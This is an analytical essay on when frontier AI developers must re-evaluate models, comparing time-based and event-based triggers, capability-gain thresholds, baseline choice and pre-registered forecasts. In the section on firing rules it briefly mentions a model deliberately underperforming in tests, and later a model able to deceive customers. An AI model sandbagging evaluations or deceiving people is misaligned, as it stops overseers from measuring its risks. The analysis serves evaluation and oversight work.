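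An older result suggests how much computation at the time of use can matter. AlphaCode, a programming system, generates many candidate solutions and selects a few to submit. Davidson and colleagues found that a version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates, even though the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. The result may not carry over to tasks where a program can't check many solutions automatically.

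A user with enough money can increase computation in this way within a day. If the developer hasn't already tested the model with a similar budget, a retest after six months may come far too late.

### How long a 5x gain could go unexamined

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model on 1 January and then improves it through post-training alone, at a steady rate equivalent to a 5x increase in effective compute over six months. The gain reaches a factor of K after 6 × ln K / ln 5 months. The table shows when each rule would require a new test. The middle column assumes a measure that counts post-training gains, and the last column assumes one that counts only pre-training loss.

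| Rule | Post-training counted | Pre-training loss only |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | after 2.6 months, and again after 5.2 | never |
| 4x | after 5.2 months | never |
| 6x | not within six months | never |
| Three-month clock | after 3 months, at 2.2x | after 3 months, at 2.2x |
| Six-month clock | after 6 months, at 5x | after 6 months, at 5x |

If a developer measures progress by pre-training loss, only the fixed interval will trigger a new test for fine-tuning gains. With a six-month interval, the model is more than 2x ahead of the tested version for almost three and a half months before the next test is due, and more than 4x ahead for about 25 days. With a three-month interval, it is more than 2x ahead for less than two weeks before the first new test. An assessment that takes a month lengthens each of these periods.

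The delay is longer if the gain comes all at once. If the whole 5x improvement comes from a reinforcement learning run that ends on 15 January, it goes unexamined for five and a half months under the six-month clock and two and a half under the three-month clock. A 5x gain in six months is much faster than Anthropic's estimate of 3x in a year, but the survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that a single technique can produce a gain of that size on some tasks.

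### Scheduled reports and trigger points since 2025

Anthropic also schedules its Risk Reports by time, every three to six months, rather than publishing them with each new model. A report must document evaluations of every model it covers, but the policy doesn't specify how recent those evaluations must be. The schedule is therefore a weaker guarantee of repeat testing than the old rule, although the company may test more often than it publishes.

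Since July 2026, Anthropic's reports have also been able to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to produce thorough reports without adding very recent changes at short notice. But if reports are six months apart, one published on 31 January might describe the models as of 1 January, and an ability that emerged on 2 January might not appear in a regular report until the end of July.

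Anthropic must publish an analysis outside the schedule when it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. These provisions can cover rapid gains between scheduled analyses, but only if the company recognises how much the model has changed.

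The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to light tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points and must describe and justify them in its framework. The code's examples are time, training compute, stages of development, user access, affordances (such as the tools available to a model) and inference compute (or test-time computation), which directly addresses longer reasoning. If the results are concerning, the company broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out a full one.

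The European Commission's code also sets a fixed interval, but for reviewing a company's framework. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must check sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works, for example because a model's capabilities have changed materially.

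OpenAI says that under the code, it decides every six months whether to update its risk report for each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It will update a report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because of further post-training.

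The first exception avoids pointless paperwork, but OpenAI can apply it reliably only if it has recent evidence about the model's capabilities. Light tests could provide this evidence. OpenAI says it "may" run them, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the European code, relies more on events. The developer runs light tests at every doubling of effective compute and after each phase of post-training. It also tests before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations. None of METR's examples calls for testing after a fixed number of months.

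### Quiet months and fast months

A fixed schedule can require a test when a model and the ways people use it have hardly changed. A full assessment then takes weeks of work to confirm an old result. The European Commission's code reduces this work by letting companies reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. But someone has to judge which parts those are, and a fixed schedule was meant to reduce reliance on such judgements.

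A more serious problem is that a fixed interval does not depend on how fast a model is improving. In the month after an assessment, a developer could finish a new round of reinforcement learning, add a web browser and allow much longer reasoning. A six-month interval would not require another test for five months. METR's list would require a test after the reinforcement learning and another before the browser was added, but it might miss better scaffolding that outsiders built without the developer's knowledge.

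A fixed interval is easy to check, however, because anyone who knows the date of the last assessment can work out when the next one is due. This matters because Anthropic has completed some evaluations late. To check compliance with a rule triggered by events, an outsider would need to know about every round of fine-tuning and every new tool, including those the company used only internally.

Developers could combine the two by running automated benchmarks every two weeks and after every major change, while keeping a six-month limit for full assessments. The benchmarks would cost little and could reveal a month of rapid gains soon after it happened, provided that testers gave the model the tools and reasoning time that real users have. Developers would still have to decide how large an improvement on those benchmarks should trigger a full assessment before the six months were up.

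## Deciding whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one tested

A developer that runs quick tests on each new version has to decide which results justify weeks of further work. Under most published rules, the developer compares the new version with a model it has already assessed, with other companies' models, or with the level of ability at which a listed hazard would call for stronger safeguards. The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the gain, because a model can be a large advance on one baseline and a minor update on another.

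### When either of two conditions is enough

Anthropic's March 2025 policy set out an explicit procedure. The company called the screening step a preliminary assessment and planned to apply it to new and existing models "as needed". It worked as follows:

1. Staff compare the model with the last one that went through a full assessment.
2. If its performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains has improved by the equivalent of a 4x increase in effective compute, the model is "notably more capable" and needs a full assessment.
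3. It also counts as notably more capable if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work have accumulated, whatever its scores.
4. If neither condition holds, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, can still order a full assessment. If the officer does not, "no further testing is necessary".

The officer could add an assessment that the two conditions did not require, but the policy gave the officer no power to waive one that they did. In practice, the officer also interpreted the policy, and so had some say over what counted as a 4x improvement.

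There was no intermediate step between the quick automated tests and a full assessment. A model that was 3.9x ahead of its baseline after five months needed no further checks, and the officer would have needed some other reason to worry about it.

A model that did not get past the screening step did not receive a full assessment. In a full assessment, Anthropic's staff had to try to bring out the model's full ability and make a "compelling case" that they were not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk. The second requirement pushed them to look beyond their existing tests.

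A gap of 4x is tolerable only while the baseline model is well short of being dangerous. The same policy used a much stricter comparison when a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide. Anthropic would then pause the training of any other model that reached the first model's effective compute (1x).

### When both conditions must hold

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework also has two conditions, but a full assessment of an updated model follows only if both hold. (The company can also skip the full assessment that normally comes before a new frontier model's first external release if the release is low-risk, such as to a few trusted testers.)

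One condition concerns how much the new version has gained over the last fully assessed checkpoint, a comparison the company calls a material capability change assessment. Staff look at the model's size, origin, benchmark scores and modality (whether it handles text, images or sound, for example). The condition holds if the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". Either is enough, so a model that learns to hold a spoken conversation might meet the condition even if its average benchmark score has not moved.

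The other condition is that the gain could undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the model's risks. Staff can judge this by running lighter versions of their tests for the listed hazards and confirming that the model is still below the relevant levels, but the framework does not require these tests.

Requiring both conditions saves effort at the cost of more misses. Suppose that each of two conditions would correctly pick out 80% of the versions that need a full assessment and wrongly pick out 20% of those that do not, and that their mistakes are independent. The results are then:

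| Rule | Versions needing an assessment that get one | Versions not needing one that get it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Either condition is enough | 96% | 36% |
| Both conditions must hold | 64% | 4% |

Real conditions are unlikely to be independent, so the true difference is probably smaller. But because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, the "either" rule is usually better for a trigger.

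Google DeepMind's risk condition also ties a general trigger to the list of hazards. Under the framework, Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels. Suppose a new version becomes far better at a dangerous task that is not on the list. It meets the gain condition, but the original justification for accepting the risk still holds because the model has reached no listed level, so on a strict reading no full assessment follows. Staff could read the risk condition more broadly, and the company looks for new risk domains in separate research. The risk condition also sensibly avoids repeating a biological weapons assessment when a model has only become much better at translating poetry.

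For models that are not on the frontier, the company "may" carry out the same comparison to see whether they need a full assessment. This lets the company examine a small model that turns out to be unusually capable, but does not require it to look for one.

### When a model might reach a threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 framework starts from the capability thresholds rather than from an earlier model. It covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. (A Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a deployment and how well they work.) OpenAI gives four examples:

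- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any agentic system, meaning one that can carry out many steps by itself, that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the change makes earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

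The example about deployment covers cases that a comparison of scores would miss. If OpenAI published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), outsiders could fine-tune it however they liked. Publishing the weights wouldn't change the model's scores, but the earlier assessment might no longer describe what people could do with it.

The clause on updates and distilled models is harder to apply. In a footnote, OpenAI says that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantises (stores with less precise numbers to save memory) from a model below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. But it has to test an update to find an unexpected gain. OpenAI runs automated hazard tests on every model the framework covers, yet an update may fall under the framework only because of such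 a gain. To apply the clause, OpenAI would need to run at least some general benchmarks on updates it expects to be harmless.

The general wording also allows a large gain between two thresholds to go untested. Suppose a model has reached the High threshold in biology and a Safeguards Report covers the risk. An update then makes it much better at biology, but not good enough to have a plausible chance of reaching the next threshold, Critical. The update needs no new tests. This is reasonable if the existing safeguards would work equally well for the stronger model, but nobody has checked whether they would.

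OpenAI leaves unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it.

### Benchmark scores as the first gate

A developer that is well behind the leading companies may not have a fully assessed model of its own to compare with. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such developers, uses benchmark scores instead. A model stays under the lighter rules as long as three things are true:

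- It scores below a cut-off on every general benchmark in a chosen set, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below a cut-off on every benchmark in a second set, which covers skills related to the listed hazards, such as laboratory work and finding security flaws.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these stops being true, the developer moves to stricter rules and carries out a full assessment. METR leaves the cut-offs blank but lists the scores of well-known models and, for some tests, human experts. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, METR lists 79% for human experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer that chose a cut-off of 50% would have to act before its model matched GPT-4o.

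Because the model must stay below every cut-off, one unusually high score is enough to start a full assessment. An average could miss this, because a model that gains 20 points in programming and nothing on nine other tests raises its average by only 2 points. The condition about training data is needed because a model trained on genetic sequences might have dangerous uses that do not show up in its answers to general questions.

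Under METR's template, developers also get some notice, because they use scaling laws to estimate how much training compute a model would need to exceed the benchmark cut-offs. They share forecasts with their chief executive and discuss scores and estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. The developer fully assesses the first model to exceed a cut-off. After that, it repeats the full assessment at least every six months, and for any model with at least 4x the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed.

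Fixed cut-offs become outdated as models improve. METR's general cut-offs are meant to be comfortably below the best scores of early 2024, and a modest new model in late 2026 may well exceed them. Almost every new model would then go to a full assessment, which is safe but defeats the purpose of having a low-effort first step. If developers instead raised the cut-offs to keep up with the best current models, a company that always stayed a year behind the frontier would never exceed them, however capable its models became. Cut-offs for hazard-related skills are less open to this problem, because METR suggests setting them well below the level of human experts as well as that of leading models, and human experts do not improve with each model release.

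### Choosing the baseline

A similar problem arises when a developer compares each version only with the one before, as in the ten-point example in the first section. A compute rule has the same weakness. If a developer fully assesses a model and then releases four updates, each equivalent to a 1.5x increase in effective compute over the one before, the fourth is equivalent to about a 5x increase over the assessed model.

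| Update | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Second | 1.5x | 2.25x |
| Third | 1.5x | 3.38x |
| Fourth | 1.5x | 5.06x |

A 4x rule never fires if the company compares each update with the previous release, but it fires at the fourth update if the company compares each one with the last fully tested model.

The number of updates before a rule of size K fires is the smallest whole number n for which

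s^n ≥ K

where s is the gain from each update. With s = 1.5 and K = 4, n is 4. With updates of only 1.1x, the rule fires at the fifteenth. When it does fire, the total gain is at least K but less than K × s, because the total was still below K one update earlier. With 1.5x updates, a 4x rule can therefore overshoot to almost 6x. Small updates are less of a problem as long as the baseline stays where it is.

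Anthropic's 2025 rule and Google DeepMind's current one both compare a new model with the last fully assessed one. Anthropic's six-month condition could also stop the drift earlier. If the four updates came two months apart, the company would have to fully assess the model at the third, when it was about 3.4x ahead. The condition would not have this effect if Anthropic restarted the six-month count with every release.

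Read loosely, OpenAI's footnote could let small capability gains add up without a new assessment. Suppose OpenAI finds that model A is below the High threshold, fine-tunes it to make model B without further assessment, and then fine-tunes B to make model C. If A's result carries over to B, it can then carry over to C, and each step may look too small to cause concern. Requiring a comparison with A, the only one of the three that OpenAI assessed, would prevent this. METR's template similarly lets a developer argue from general capabilities that a model lacks a dangerous skill only by comparing it with a model that has itself been through the evaluations.

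Developers must also decide which of the old model's scores to use as the baseline. The hypothetical company from the first section orders a full assessment after a gain of ten points. Suppose its model scored 52 in the January assessment. Staff then find better prompts, with which the January model scores 58 and a new version scores 63. The new version's gain is 11 points over the original score, which is enough to trigger a full assessment, but only 5 over the retest score. The retest better measures how much the model itself has improved, but the original score is the better baseline for a trigger because the January assessment only covered what the model could do with the old prompts.

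When a company has several earlier models, it is also unclear which one to compare a new model against. Suppose it assesses a large model with 100 units of effective compute, then a small one with 20, and then trains a third with 90. The third has 4.5 times the effective compute of the last model assessed, but slightly less than the most capable one. Comparing it with the last model triggers another assessment, which may be unnecessary. The company can avoid this by comparing it with the most capable model, but that assumes a model that is less capable overall isn't ahead in any dangerous skill.

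Another option is to keep one named model as the baseline. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It did this because it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". With a fixed baseline, small gains add up no matter how many releases they are spread across. But once the company's models clearly exceed the baseline, every new frontier model needs a report, and the comparison no longer saves any work.

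### A comparison without a number

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has included a looser comparison. Under the original wording, if Anthropic publicly released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than any in its most recent Risk Report, it would publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. The policy did not define "significantly" by a numerical factor or name a test for measuring it.

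Anthropic has since changed the baseline. In the July 2026 version, it compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed, including in a system card (the document that accompanies a new model). The change probably dates from May, when the company revised its approach to these analyses.

The difference matters for a company that releases models often. Suppose a Risk Report in January covers model A, and Anthropic releases three more models by April, each 1.5x ahead of the last. Under the February wording, Anthropic would compare all three with A until the next Risk Report. The April model would be about 3.4x ahead of A, which is hard to call insignificant. Under the July wording, if Anthropic had analysed the March model's risks in a system card, that model would be part of the baseline, and the April model would be only 1.5x ahead.

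This differs somewhat from the drift in the earlier example, because a model moves the baseline only if Anthropic has published an analysis of its risks. If a system card omits that analysis, the baseline stays where it was and the gap continues to grow. The weakness is that a limited analysis may be enough to move the baseline. In 2025, only a full assessment could do so. Now a public analysis can, and the policy does not specify how thorough it must be. The policy refers to analysis of risks from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment "or" automated research, so a model might join the baseline after an analysis of just one of them. Anthropic could conclude in a series of system cards that each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, without anyone thoroughly testing the latest one.

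The two rules also differ in what happens when a model is found to be notably more capable. Under the 2025 rule, the model went through a full assessment, with requirements for how hard staff had to try to bring out its abilities. Under Anthropic's current rule, the company publishes an analysis. A good analysis will usually need new tests, but the comparison no longer triggers any specific testing.

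### Numbers or judgement

A numerical deadline makes it possible to notice small delays that would not break a promise to test "regularly". When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found, and publicly reported, that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.

Anthropic instead concluded from the same review that its policies needed more flexibility, because the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, and so their evaluations. This supports the longer interval Anthropic then adopted, but it is a weaker argument against using numbers at all.

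Numbers also help staff notice when small gains add up to a large one. Four gains of 1.5x, for example, multiply to more than 4x. If staff instead ask each time whether a model is significantly more capable, they may reasonably answer no four times in a row. Their idea of what is significant may also change during rapid progress, so that a gain that would have alarmed them two years earlier comes to seem routine.

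The main argument for judgement is that "more capable" has no agreed unit, and effective compute is an unreliable substitute for one. An experienced evaluator may notice that a model has started to plan over several days even though its benchmark scores have barely changed. Google DeepMind's reference to "meaningful new capabilities" allows for such evidence, which a purely numerical rule would exclude.

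But the people who exercise the judgement usually work for the company that wants to release the model. In its analysis of Anthropic's 2026 policy, GovAI welcomed the new reports but noted that they still largely relied on self-reporting. It thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. These comments concern the policy as a whole, but they apply to the screening test too. A 4x rule based on a poor measure may give outsiders too much confidence.

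Numerical commitments were also less binding than they looked, because Anthropic could always revise its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary written from inside the company, makes this point in response to readers it expects to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". Anthropic must, however, publish any new version by the date it takes effect and list the changes, so outsiders could see that the factor of four had been removed. If staff gradually come to expect a larger gain before they call a model significantly more capable, nobody outside the company can tell, because the policy's text stays the same.

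A developer can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would change its mind. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If OpenAI wrote that its reasoning depended on the model failing a particular laboratory test at least 90% of the time, staff could check every update against that condition. If the condition were "a major increase in capability", they would still have to decide what counts as major.

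Anthropic's 2025 arrangement still seems the best of these designs, despite its flawed measure. It used a numerical threshold to set the minimum amount of testing, allowed judgement to add more, and moved the baseline only after a full assessment. A developer could keep that structure but replace effective compute with a set of difficult tasks, run on the finished model with its tools. The developer would have to choose a new threshold and defend it with limited evidence. If the threshold was too high, the officer could still order an assessment, and if it was too low, the company would lose some weeks to unnecessary tests.

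## Using forecasts made in advance to decide what counts as a surprise

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers updated models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". To apply this clause, a company needs a record of what it expected. A developer that asks whether a score of 61% is surprising only after seeing it can usually find a reason why it isn't, such as a larger model, better prompts, or a similar score from a competitor's model. Staff who want to release the model also have a motive to find such a reason. Under a forecast trigger, the developer writes down the result it expects before running the test, and examines the model more closely if the actual result is too far from the forecast.

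### What a forecast has to specify

A note that says "we expect a moderate improvement in programming" would fit almost any result. A usable forecast specifies six things:

- the task, including the version of the benchmark and how testers grade partly correct answers;
- the model, down to the checkpoint and the post-training behind it;
- the date of the forecast, and the date after which it lapses;
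- the elicitation effort, such as the tools, the number of attempts and the computing time for each answer;
- an interval with a stated probability, which tells readers how large an error the forecasters consider normal;
- the firing rule, which defines the results that lead to a full assessment.

A forecast can easily leave the elicitation method vague, even though that method can greatly change a score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With a simple scaffold that had three tools and a limit of 50 messages, the model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. A forecast of "25% to 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would have been right for the simple scaffold but much too low for the best public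 one.

Forecasts also become less accurate as they age. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) treats an old test result as a prediction of the next one. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's performance more than doubled when the earlier evaluation was 12 months old instead of one month old. A developer cannot correct for age by adding a few points to the old result, because the performance of the same two GPT-5.6 models fell over time on one other dataset and rose on another.

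### Setting the firing rule

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will score 40% on a planning test, with a 90% interval from 30% to 52%. The developer will carry out a full assessment if the score is above 52%. The model scores 61%, which triggers the assessment.

If the developer's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about 5% of ordinary results will fall above the upper end, so this test has a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A score of 61% is well beyond that limit. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the upper half of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 7.3 points, and a result at least 21 points above the forecast would occur by chance about once in 500 tests. Large errors may be more common than a bell curve implies, but the result would still be unusual.

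A score below 30% would not fire the trigger, but it would still deserve attention, because a broken tool or a model that deliberately underperforms in tests could cause it.

False alarms become a problem when a developer uses many benchmarks. If each of n independent benchmarks has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a developer tracks 20 benchmarks and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming they occur independently. Most models would then set off a full assessment even if nothing unusual had happened, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. If the developer lowers the rate to 0.25% for each benchmark, the overall chance falls to about 5%. It could also require several surprises before starting a full assessment.

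| Rule for 20 independent benchmarks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Any result above its 5% limit | 64.2% |
| Two or more results above their 5% limits | 26.4% |
| Three or more results above their 5% limits | 7.5% |
| Any result above its 0.25% limit | 4.9% |

A stricter limit makes real surprises easier to miss. In the planning example, tightening the limit from 5% to 0.25% raises the score needed to fire the trigger from 52% to about 60.5%, so a score of 61% only just fires it. If the model has made a real advance and its results now centre on 55%, with the same spread as before, the trigger fires about 66% of the time under the 5% limit but only about 23% under the 0.25% limit.

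Waiting for three surprises works well for detecting a broad improvement, but it would miss a model that had become startlingly good at one thing. A developer concerned about unlisted abilities could combine the last two rules in the table and order a full assessment after three moderate surprises or one extreme one. The combined false-alarm rate would be at most about 12%.

Scores on real benchmarks are strongly correlated. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that one underlying factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in 77 models' scores on a range of standard benchmarks, and three factors explained about 97%. A model that is better overall than its developer expected will therefore tend to beat many forecasts at once. If all 20 results were perfectly correlated, the chance of a false alarm would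 be 5%, compared with 64% if they were independent, but 20 surprises would be no more informative than one.

To look for unusual abilities, a developer can estimate a model's general ability from easy benchmarks, then predict how a model of that ability should do on a harder task. A score above this prediction is more likely to point to a new, specific skill than a high score that fits the model's other results.

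### How accurate forecasts have been

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts that the company registered before the model finished training. They concerned HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI extrapolated from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the relationship

−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. For example, if a small model typically has a pass rate of 10% and k is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the pass rate to about 56%. If k is 0.15, the prediction is 44%, and if k is 0.25, it is 66%. A small error in the slope can therefore use up most of a reasonable interval.

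OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It found its predictions very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method worked only for problems that every smaller model could solve at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. This seriously limits its use as a trigger, since a new ability may first appear on a problem that no smaller model can solve. Trends can also reverse. Larger models had tended to do worse on a group of tasks that included Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 did much better on that task, where extending the earlier trend would have predicted a low score.

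Ruan and colleagues used models from many developers, which gave them far more data than a single company's smaller versions. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on standard benchmarks and reduce them to three underlying factors.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates these factors to performance on a harder task.
3. Measure a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks and read its predicted performance on the harder task from the curve.

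In their main test, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and checked the predictions on 30 stronger ones. The benchmark factors predicted performance much better than training compute did. In a separate test, they used much weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's results on agent tasks, which require many actions in a row.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before many of the test models existed. Four months later, they checked the curves against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and reported that the predictions had held up for several abilities that had been thought to appear suddenly.

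This method could work well between a screening step and a full assessment. The developer would run the easy benchmarks, record a prediction for each harder task, and then test the model on those tasks. The method can't give months of warning, because it needs the new model's own benchmark scores. The predictions might be less reliable for models that reason at length, because Ruan and colleagues mostly studied simple prompting and basic scaffolds. They also didn't correct for models that had seen benchmark questions in training.

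Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast frontier models further ahead. They compared six methods on 38 existing models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict newer ones. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the main factor behind several benchmark scores or an Elo rating, which is based on users' choices between pairs of answers. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) for frontier models, in percentage points.

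| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main benchmark factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a 90% interval for the best method extends about 13 points on either side of the forecast. The interval in the planning example, from 30% to 52%, is slightly narrower than that. Intervals for distant forecasts should be wider still, because some of the test periods covered only two months and included few frontier models.

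In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%. They warned that progress might be faster because they had fitted the method mostly to models from before developers began to rely on longer reasoning.

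Their forecasts of when models would reach a given score were much less certain. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they expected agents to match the human expert baseline around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents could therefore match the baseline more than a year before the central forecast, and a developer could still not count it as a surprise. Several frameworks list the automation of AI research as a hazard, so a narrower forecast would be especially valuable here.

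Performance on individual tasks is also harder to forecast than average performance. Pimpale and colleagues cite work by David Owen, who found that he could predict models' combined performance on a large collection of tasks but not their performance on particular ones.

Developers can also make forecasts while a model is still training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first 20% of each, together with its settings, a description and some of its code. The forecasters included 11 language models and several statistical methods. Zhao and colleagues scored them with

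skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from assuming no further change)

and averaged the error ratios across runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than repeating the last observed value scores 0.

On smooth loss curves, the best language model had a skill of 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62, so both removed about two-thirds of the error. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably identify runs that would later fail. Showing a language model how related runs had developed reduced its error on loss curves by 39%, which suggests that a developer's private records would help with forecasting.

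The weaker results on reward curves matter because reinforcement learning is now an important source of new abilities. Early in a run, a developer could still record a predicted range for the reward, then test a checkpoint if training went much better than predicted. But reward and loss are only indirect evidence of what the finished model can do.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A forecast based on weaker models assumes that their results contain some sign of what stronger models will do. Wei, Tay and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody can therefore predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. The paper's appendix lists 137 emergent abilities, according to a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in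 Large Language Models* (2025).

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that some of these abilities were a "mirage" created by how researchers measured them. Many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer, which can make steady progress look like a jump, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task. A measure that gives partial credit may show smooth improvement across the same models.

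Small tests can create the same impression. If a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 61% chance of failing all of 100 attempts. Researchers may then record the ability as absent when it is rare. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of no successes falls below 1%.

Ruan and colleagues added that some earlier studies had compared too few models. With only five models spread over a very wide range of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. They re-examined four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With many more models, performance on each task followed a smooth curve. Ruan and colleagues could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where performance would start to rise.

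The argument about measurement doesn't explain every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes several tasks on which performance jumped sharply even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic, French–English translation and writing words in a phonetic alphabet. Performance that improves smoothly may also still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) still regarded the prediction of particular abilities as unsolved.

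For a trigger, whether the developer measured the right thing beforehand matters more than whether an ability is "truly" emergent. A cyberattacker needs the whole attack to work, so the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of danger. Partial scores are more useful for forecasting because they start to rise earlier. A developer can record both, forecast the partial score, and use that forecast to estimate success on the complete task.

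Intermediate skills can also provide earlier warning, because weaker models may already have some of the components of more dangerous abilities. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposed that developers replace their broad capability thresholds with a standard list of these components, which he called "precursory capabilities". He wanted to make frameworks more precise and easier to compare, but such a list would also help forecasters.

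The firing rule should also account for the shape of the curve. On the S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues and Pimpale and colleagues used, an improvement in underlying ability that raises a score from 50% to 62% would raise a score of 5% only to 8%. A developer that sets the same ten-point limit for both tasks will notice the first improvement and ignore the second. It can avoid this by measuring surprises on the underlying scale (the logarithm of the odds of success), provided that it runs enough attempts to tell 5% from 8%.

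If some abilities appear without any earlier sign, a forecast will fail to predict them, but a forecast trigger can still detect them. For example, if the developer predicts a score near zero and the model scores 30%, the trigger fires. However, this works only if the new ability affects the score on a test the developer runs. If nobody has thought to test whether a model can deceive customers over several weeks, there is no forecast or result to compare for that skill.

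### What developers have promised

OpenAI's beta framework (2023) made the Preparedness team responsible for the technical work, including forecasting changes in catastrophic risk. The team was to summarise the evidence for any early warning and report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and its board. OpenAI wanted the forecasts to give it time to prepare safeguards, and a forecast alone could be enough to restrict a model.

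OpenAI had no rule for wrong forecasts. If the team predicted little change and a model then improved sharply, the general duty to test after any "non-trivial capability change" might apply. But the wrong forecast did not itself require the team to examine the model further, even if the team learned something important about the limits of its understanding.

Anthropic's March 2025 policy came closer to providing a baseline for a forecast trigger. During each full assessment, staff informally estimated the model's performance "on the same tasks" at the start of the next round of testing, so each forecast had a set of tasks and an approximate date. But the policy did not require a forecast range or a rule for when a result would trigger a re-examination, and Anthropic said it had to improve the estimates before it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

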